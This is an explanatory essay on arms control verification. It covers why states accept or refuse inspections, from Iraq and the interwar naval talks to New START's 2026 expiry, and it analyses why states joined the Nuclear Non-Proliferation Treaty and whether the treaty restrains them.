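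Thorough inspections, however, were dangerous for Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide.

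Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in concluding that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and although inspectors entered presidential sites after returning in November 2002, the invasion still followed a few months later. There is better evidence about why Iraq obstructed inspectors than about what would have satisfied the United States.

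The talks between the world wars are a cleaner test, because the same governments considered several kinds of weapon at once. They limited large warships but never agreed on armies or aircraft. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since Britain and France believed Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had worked. But the Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

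The British objection doesn't quite match the model, because Britain feared that France would find out how little a British promise of help against Germany was worth, not that France would attack. Apparently, inspections can reveal too much even when a friendly state carries them out.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited what they could monitor without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they didn't want inspectors in their own missile factories either. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, a similar agreement that needed no inspectors. It limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites could photograph silos.

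In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman credit the Soviet Union's change of mind to better satellites. They also mention that a freeze in 1964 would have left it behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, which may explain the change just as well. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since 1960, so having satellites can't be the whole explanation, though their pictures did improve. The limits also covered only what satellites could count, which left room for competition. Both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads grew while launchers stayed capped.

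The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The Soviet Union had a similar problem because one of its factories made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike. American negotiators proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

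Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. According to memoirs and Politburo records, they concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this reassessment as a cause of the treaty. It could also have resulted from wanting one, since a government eager for a deal has reason to decide that inspections are safe.

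### New START: from inspections to no limits

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, so each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile of their choice, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes.

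New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the two governments extended the treaty by five years in 2021. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The following month it stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. The United States withheld its data in return. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical limits.

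President Vladimir Putin argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Ukraine was attacking its bomber bases with Western help. His argument is a nearly textbook example of the transparency–security trade-off. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, says Russia had a more political motive and was using the treaty as leverage to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The two motives are compatible, but Russia abandoned the part of the treaty that exposed its bases and kept the part that restrained the United States, which fits Putin's explanation slightly better than it fits a simple threat.

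The treaty allowed only one extension, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and, on the day the treaty expired, said he opposed keeping its limits and wanted a better deal, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026). He also wanted China to take part. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the same case in an essay that RFE/RL summarised, arguing that Russia's suspension had already made the treaty unworkable and that the growth of China's arsenal from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 had made limits on only two countries obsolete.

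The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that New START's expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. The informal commitments that followed were vague. The day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry announced that neither side had any further obligations, but Russian officials then said that Russia would stay within the central limits for as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*). In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if both sides meant to honour such a deal, compliance would have been hard to check without inspections.

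Estimates cited in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) put each side at about 1,770 deployed warheads this year. This is above the old limit of 1,550 but is not evidence of a build-up, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whereas independent estimates usually count the weapons stored at bomber bases. If both sides stay near the old limits for several years, that would suggest the treaty had mostly recorded force levels they already wanted. A few months is too short to tell, because adding warheads across a whole missile force takes much longer. In October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the United States should start adding warheads.

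Talks on a replacement had not begun in any format by December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

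China has consistently refused to join reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Equal limits would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their lead or let China build up to their level, while under unequal limits China would have to accept the kind of lower rank that Japan rejected in 1934.

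## Why most states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. More than 180 states have accepted this lower rank, although some states have refused a lower rank in other arms control, as Japan did in 1934 and China does now.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a non-proliferation treaty because they expected the bomb to spread. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 25 or more nuclear-armed states (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). His defence secretary thought eight more countries might soon build a bomb: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). China, India, Israel and South Africa did, while the other four joined the NPT without building one.

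### The terms and the members

Articles I and II set out the central exchange. Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and all other members promise not to make or acquire any. A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify, but India does not, so it could join only by giving up its bombs.

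Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V also offered them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, but the technique was later abandoned.

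Article VI requires members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but not to conclude them, and it sets no timetable. Cameron cites Matthew Harries's explanation that enough non-nuclear states valued each other's restraint too much to hold out for a stronger commitment. The wording also let their governments present membership as a policy for peace rather than as accepting second-class status.

The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and it took effect in March 1970. Unlike the test-ban treaty, it could take effect without the states most likely to refuse. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A member can leave on the same grounds as under the test-ban treaty, but with three months' notice instead of six.

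The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though the legality of this is still disputed. Palestine was the last to join, in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as non-members. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear programme, so the real holdouts are the other three. Iran is still a member, though its parliament was debating withdrawal in November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)).

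### West Germany: protection and a say over inspections

West Germany faced the Soviet army without nuclear weapons of its own. It relied on an American promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In 1963 the United States agreed to keep a large force in the country more or less permanently. This security guarantee made a German bomb less necessary and riskier, because building one would have endangered the American commitment.

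West Germany also wanted a say in NATO's nuclear planning, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. In late 1966 the superpowers compromised. The United States quietly dropped a plan for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union accepted a permanent West German seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and stopped pressing for a ban on "nuclear sharing", under which allied crews train to deliver American bombs in wartime. Cameron traces the vague language of Articles I and II to this bargain.

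The remaining dispute was over inspections. West German industry feared that IAEA inspectors would pass commercial secrets to competitors, and it resented that the nuclear-weapon states didn't have to admit inspectors at all. The United States and Britain responded in 1967 by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspection. West Germany and its neighbours also insisted on keeping Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, and in 1973 they agreed with the IAEA on how the two bodies would share the work. The concern was about trade more than defence. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that states can tolerate intensive nuclear inspections because the technology has few other military uses for inspectors to uncover.

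American protection made the treaty acceptable to West Germany, which signed in 1969. It ratified only on 2 May 1975, together with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, after the terms had been settled.

### South Korea: a supplier's threat and a protector's threat

South Korea also had an American guarantee but was losing confidence in it. As the United States withdrew from Vietnam, President Park Chung Hee began taking steps towards a bomb. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, a few weeks after a US senator moved to hold up a loan for a Korean reactor. Many scholars concluded that American pressure had worked.

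*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) presents documents suggesting that South Korea ratified because of pressure from Canada. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, which embarrassed Canada. In December the Canadian cabinet decided to sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified the NPT, and in January 1975 the Canadian foreign minister put this in writing. South Korean ministers recommended acceptance on 23 January. On the same day, an American official told a Canadian diplomat that the United States had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with South Korea. By 26 February the Canadian embassy knew that Park had decided to ratify. Park formally approved ratification on 7 March, the day the senator introduced his resolution, but he had made the decision at least nine days earlier.

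American pressure mattered more after South Korea ratified the treaty. South Korea continued its weapons programme and planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant, and it cancelled the weapons programme in December 1976, partly because it had made little technical progress.

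O'Mahoney suggests that Canada could be blunter because it had much less at stake in the alliance. A protector's leverage is awkward to use, because an ally that loses its protection has more reason to want a bomb.

### Ukraine: fuel, money and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive fuel for its power reactors and American help paying to dismantle the missiles.

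Ukraine also wanted protection. It joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, the same day that Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Unlike West Germany's guarantee, these security assurances did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine.

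A memo published by the Stanton Foundation gives more credit to the norm against proliferation. The treaty had no category for a state that inherited nuclear weapons, so Ukrainian politicians who wanted to keep them had to justify an exception. The norm also made the great powers' threats look legitimate when they might otherwise have provoked a backlash. The norm's effect is therefore hard to separate from that of the inducements, because it worked partly by making pressure easier to apply.

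Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops, and Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council. The fuel and money Ukraine received for disarming had been useful because they arrived while it still had warheads to withhold. But it had to rely on the security assurances for decades after the warheads were gone, a kind of risk that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take in 1946. A state in Ukraine's position today would have good reason to discount a similar promise, especially one from a neighbour it fears.

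Ukraine might not have been able to deter Russia even if it had refused to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. It would have had to take control of them and maintain them, at great expense and against the opposition of both Russia and the United States. Russia's invasions have made written assurances less likely to persuade the next state to disarm, but so far no member has left the NPT in response.

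### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa: when the reasons for a bomb disappeared

Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the NPT for more than two decades. Under military rule, each built enrichment plants closed to international inspectors, partly because the other was doing so. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and their presidents soon toured each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes and agreed to admit the IAEA as well. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

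They had therefore settled the problem between themselves before they joined the treaty. Domestic politics made the deal possible and reciprocity sustained it. Joining mostly formalized this change, though it also added a permanent promise to the rest of the world.

South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining in July 1991. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the white government was preparing to give up power. Zambia and Zimbabwe, which had also stayed out, joined the same year.

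### A different price for each state

The pattern in these cases closely resembles the one in Verdier (2008). *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer, and the right to build a bomb as something that other states sell at different prices.

In the model, each state has one rival. Let z be what is at stake between them and c the cost of a bomb, with z larger than c. A state gets z − c if it alone arms, 0 if neither does, −c if both do and −z if only its rival does. Whatever the rival does, giving up the bomb costs z − c. If the nuclear powers impose a penalty d on states that stay out, the smallest reward that will bring a state in is

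a = z − c − d.

They must also deter cheating. If a cheat has a chance q of escaping notice and keeping the reward, the penalty for those who are caught must be at least

s = (z − c)q/(1 − q) + d.

Suppose the penalty for staying out is 1 and a cheat has an even chance of escaping. A state with z = 6 and c = 2 then needs a reward of 3 to join, and the penalty for cheating must be 5. If the penalty for staying out rises to 2, the necessary reward falls to 2, but the necessary penalty for cheating rises to 6. Treating outsiders more harshly brings in states that are more reluctant to join, and these are harder to keep from cheating.

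A treaty has to offer every state the same terms, so it gives some states more than they need to join. Suppose three states need rewards of 1, 2 and 6. A treaty generous enough for all of them would give each state 6, or 18 in total. A treaty that gives each state 2, along with a private deal worth 4 for the most reluctant one, requires only 10 in total, plus the trouble of negotiating separately. If the third state's restraint is worth less to the nuclear powers than the reward it needs, they will leave it out and may punish it. Verdier therefore sorts states into those that joined on the treaty's terms alone, those that needed extra bribes or threats, and those that wanted more than their restraint was worth.

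Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), put more weight on the superpowers' cooperation. They argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and joined willingly. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few of them. Neither superpower had to worry that the other would take advantage by letting its own allies arm.

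A simpler possibility is that states joined early when they gave up little. In a 2004 paper, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar examined when states joined, including whether a defence pact offset the effect of a dangerous neighbourhood.

| Explanation | Who joins early | Who joins late | Who never joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sacrifice | States with little use for a bomb | States with dangerous rivals or the means to build a bomb | States that most want one |
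| Tailored bribes and threats (Verdier) | States with little use for a bomb, and allies that already have protection | States that need a special deal | States whose price is too high |
| Superpower collusion (Coe and Vaynman) | The willing majority | States that yield to joint pressure | States that the superpowers can't or won't coerce |

### Testing the explanations against the dates

The early joiners don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly, as did most members of NATO and the Soviet bloc, and all three explanations predict this. Sweden is more informative, because it could have built a bomb and had no ally to protect it. Its prime minister had told the United States in 1963 that Sweden's decision about building a bomb would depend on whether West Germany got one, so the treaty benefited Sweden by restraining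 other countries.

Verdier tested the theory on about 150 countries, using a model that estimates how each factor changes the chance that a state outside the treaty will ratify it in a given year. A long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered that chance by 41%, while a superpower's defence guarantee raised it by 71%. Richer and larger countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, took longer to ratify. The effect of guarantees appears only when Verdier accounts separately for the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America, whose members were slow to join for reasons Verdier can't explain.

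The total number of members made no noticeable difference to states' decisions to join, which is evidence against the idea that they joined to conform. It is also hard to reconcile with Kaplow's finding that wide membership reassured governments. Verdier's results give some sign that states joined sooner when their neighbours had. Governments may therefore have been reassured mostly by their neighbours' membership, since a state like Argentina had little to fear from a nuclear-armed state in Asia.

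All three explanations fit the mid-1970s less well. West Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea had American protection, yet they took between five and eight years to ratify. Their industries help explain the delay, and so does American policy. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press other countries to join. In January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister that Japan "might take its time", to keep potential enemies worried, and then asked him to forget the remark. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger privately repeated the message the following year. Japanese opponents of the treaty used reports of these conversations to argue that the United States didn't want Japan to join. American policy changed only after the Indian test, and Japan ratified in June 1976.

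A theory of steady superpower collusion is hard to reconcile with a president who encouraged an ally to stay out, or with Canada's part in the South Korean decision. The theory better explains how the treaty came to exist. Coe and Vaynman also find support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, summarises the historian Leopoldo Nuti's objection to their account of the superpowers' motives. Coe and Vaynman think trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China, drove the superpowers together, while Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to each superpower's growing ability to destroy the other.

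France and China are hard to explain if states joined because they had little to give up. Both could have joined in 1968 and kept their nuclear weapons, but they waited until 1992. Joining would have required almost no military sacrifice, so they must have objected largely to a system that the two superpowers had designed.

Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of other years. Verdier attributes the slowdown to a split among the countries that sold nuclear technology, which made it easier for states to buy the technology without joining, and the later recovery to the sellers' renewed cooperation. The timing fits, but the recovery also coincided with the end of the Cold War, the fall of apartheid and the arrival of new states from the former Soviet Union. Verdier writes that the late joiners outside the former Soviet Union received no special bribes or threats,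 though the same article partly credits American diplomacy for South Africa's decision to join. Most of these late joiners seem to have joined because they had to give up less to do so than before.

India, Pakistan and Israel fit the idea that some states stayed out because other countries would not grant the concessions they wanted in return for joining. India asked the nuclear powers to disarm, which Verdier points out would have weakened the guarantees that kept other countries from building bombs. The United States also had other priorities. It wanted support in the region after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so it exempted India from sanctions under President Carter and gave Pakistan full military aid until 1990.

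### Did civilian nuclear technology bring states in?

Statistical evidence suggests that members did not receive more civilian nuclear technology than non-members, which weakens the claim that access to it was their reward for joining. O'Mahoney reports Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 finding that membership, on average, either had no effect on whether a state received such technology or made a cooperation agreement less likely. The political scientist Dane Swango found no shared understanding during the negotiations that states would receive aid in return for joining. The treaty let members trade with non-members, and the United States was wary of cutting off important non-members such as Brazil.

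O'Mahoney's cases show why such averages can mislead. After the 1973 oil crisis, Italy needed uranium and credit for new power stations. Canada would consider supplying uranium only after Italy ratified the treaty, and American officials hinted that loans were at risk. Italy first sought a waiver that would have secured its fuel without the treaty. When that failed, it ratified, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that its uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" deliveries on ratification. Nobody had to cut off Italy or South Korea, so neither would appear in the data as a country that lost supplies by staying out.

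The threat to withhold nuclear technology from states outside the NPT had to be believable. In 1974 the United States offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, and Japanese opponents immediately cited the offers as proof that Japan could get fuel without joining. Japanese industry came to support the treaty only after the United States had tightened its conditions and the main suppliers had begun to coordinate their exports. Fear of losing technology therefore seems to have been a stronger inducement than the promise of more. The threat worked on countries that were building nuclear power stations, but it would have meant little to a country with no reactors.

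Civilian aid can also help a country towards a bomb, as it did in India. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle. Some of this may reflect selection, because a government already thinking about a bomb has more reason to ask for such help. Still, most recipients never tried to build one. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to detect and sanctions more painful. South Korea's reactors, for example, brought it closer to having plutonium but also gave Canada and the United States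 something to withhold.

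## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty changes what its members do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. Nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than the 25 Kennedy feared. But many members joined when they had little use for a bomb, and they might have behaved the same way without the treaty.

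### Why a clean record proves little

Abram and Antonia Chayes were optimistic about compliance because they thought few governments break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or staff, or the time needed to make changes. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so they recommended clearer rules, open reporting and technical help. Some breaches of the NPT fit this description. New members have eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, and dozens of small countries with no nuclear industry missed the deadline, some by decades.

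George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who criticised the Chayeses' work, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Few states gain by breaking a shallow treaty, so it needs no enforcement. Cheating on a deeper treaty brings larger gains, so the penalty must also be larger. A researcher who studies mostly shallow treaties will find that states comply with little punishment, and may wrongly conclude that deep treaties don't need punishment either.

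The NPT sets the same rules for every non-nuclear state, but it required almost nothing of Senegal and a great deal of South Korea. The average compliance rate combines both kinds of member, and Senegal's compliance is no evidence about what restrains a government that wants a bomb.

An invented example shows how badly a simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and never start a programme. The other 20 want them, and half of those states start a programme. All 80 uninterested states and four of the interested ones join a treaty, which has no effect on any state's behaviour.

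| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| States with no interest in a bomb | 80 | 0 |
| States that want a bomb | 4 | 16 |
| Weapons programmes | 2 | 8 |
| Share with a programme | 2.4% | 50% |

Treaty members are about 95% less likely than non-members to start a nuclear weapons programme, but the whole difference is a selection effect. Among the 20 states interested in nuclear weapons, half of the members and half of the non-members start one.

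Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose the great powers push all 20 interested states into the treaty, where inspections cut the number of programmes from ten to five, while 20 of the uninterested states stay out. Then 5 of the 80 members have programmes and none of the 20 outsiders do, so the treaty looks harmful even though it prevented five programmes. This scenario has some precedent, since South Korea ratified the NPT under Canadian pressure while it was working towards a bomb.

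### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used data for 1970 to 2000, treating each country in each year as a separate case. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying the NPT as a measure of how willing it already was to commit itself. They then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and resembled them in other respects.

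In the matched sample, members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If the matching worked, the treaty prevented more than four-fifths of the programmes these members would otherwise have had.

The results of earlier studies were much less clear. Of the 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarise, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This is partly because governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended. There are also so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change a study's conclusion.

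CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises a more basic objection, that better data might not help. Some members never wanted a bomb. Some wanted one, joined under pressure and then found that inspections made a programme too risky. In others, a new government with nuclear ambitions inherited a commitment it would not have made. All of them have good reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so no dataset can reliably tell them apart. The article suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question".

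Fuhrmann and Lupu anticipated part of this objection. They tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong. Minor omissions are therefore unlikely to reverse the result, but a leader's secret wish for a bomb might, because it probably matters more than anything the researchers could measure.

Researchers could separate the treaty's effect from states' existing nuclear plans by studying states that joined for unrelated reasons. Some of Canada's nuclear customers come close, because India's 1974 test led Canada to demand that its customers ratify the treaty whatever their intentions. But only a few countries depended on Canada for nuclear supplies. Canadian pressure could also have discouraged weapons programmes directly, so studying these countries would not isolate the treaty's effect.

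Political scientists have had the same argument about an International Monetary Fund rule that bars members that accept it from restricting payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein put the figure at 13 and attributed the difference to selection. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the difference came from other choices in the statistical model, such as how to account for the passage of time. When they held those choices constant, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 13.7 points to 9.8 for countries that had just imposed restrictions, and from 16.4 to 12.9 a year later.

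Simmons and Hopkins also argue that evidence of selection does not show that a treaty fails to constrain those that join. If breaking any treaty would hurt a government, governments that expect to break it should stay out. A government may join sincerely and later be tempted to break the treaty by something it did not foresee, but by then it has staked its reputation on complying. The reputation argument applies only partly to nuclear weapons, because currency restrictions are public, whereas a secret enrichment plant damages a government's reputation only if someone finds it.

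The NPT probably restrains some of its members, but how much is very uncertain. The 2016 estimate also covers a period that ended before North Korea left the treaty, Libya gave up its programme and outsiders learned how far Iran had got. These three cases are a better guide to how the restraint works, because in each one a member broke the rules and other states had to decide what to do.

### North Korea: caught early, stopped only for a while

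The IAEA used to check mainly the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden programme, its board confirmed that inspectors should also look for undeclared material. North Korea was among the first countries where this mattered.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, nearly five years late. The Chayeses' argument that noncompliance is often unintentional could explain some of this delay, since the IAEA had first sent North Korea the wrong form, but the rest looks deliberate.

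North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, and in a tiny amount. Within months of arriving, inspectors had samples indicating that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the decision one day before the notice period ran out.

The United States considered bombing the North Korean reactor, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, so it negotiated. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal on one day's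 notice, arguing that it had already served 89 days of the required 90 in 1993. The Security Council did not penalise the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The inspections worked better than the response to them. They gave other governments a warning more than thirteen years before North Korea's nuclear test, and North Korea apparently could not finish a bomb with inspectors present. But a side payment was what kept it from making more plutonium in the 1990s, and when the payment ended, no state was willing to use force. Downs and his co-authors would have expected this from a deep commitment with weak enforcement.

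### Libya: a programme that inspectors missed

Libya signed the NPT in 1968 under its king. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew him the following year, ratified the treaty in 1975 and sought a bomb anyway. In the late 1990s Libya began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It also obtained a weapon design. IAEA inspectors visited Libya's declared research reactor during these years but did not discover the purchases.

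American and British intelligence agencies discovered Libya's nuclear weapons programme by penetrating A. Q. Khan's supply network. Libya opened secret talks with the American and British governments in March 2003, and in October the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams removed the most sensitive equipment, the IAEA verified the dismantling, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions over the next few years.

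The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began days after Libya's first approach, with persuading Gaddafi to give up his nuclear programme. The invasion may have hastened his decision, but Libya had been trying to escape its isolation since at least 1999, when it offered to discuss its chemical weapons in talks with American officials. Libya was also still years from a bomb despite having bought a great deal of equipment, so the programme Gaddafi traded away had little military value to him.

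The treaty's part in this was modest. It made Libya's purchases illegal, which helped the United States and Britain justify their demands, and it supplied inspectors whom both sides could accept. It did not prevent or expose the programme.

In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Libya to protect civilians during an uprising against Gaddafi. Rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 bargain as a way of disarming a country before attacking it.

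### Iran: from inspections to air strikes

An Iranian exile group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then documented the programme. In 2006 its board referred Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted closer inspections and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

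Enriching uranium under inspection does not in itself breach the NPT. The dispute over Iran's compliance concerned uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States joined in, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026).

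The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. They also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites an IAEA figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since the strikes.

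Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that June and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum signed in June set a 60-day period for talks on ending the war, but the period ended in August without a final agreement.

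Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow, and that it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of attack. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The four Western powers on the board accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and argue that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

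Iran would have a reason to refuse inspections now whether or not it wanted a bomb. Inspectors would learn which equipment survived and where the uranium is, and a government that fears another attack would expect that information to reach its enemies. This is a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. A government that did want a bomb would make the same argument, and nobody outside Iran can tell whether it wants one. The attacks set the enrichment programme back, but they also replaced monthly checks with a detection lag that has reached seventeen months and is still growing.

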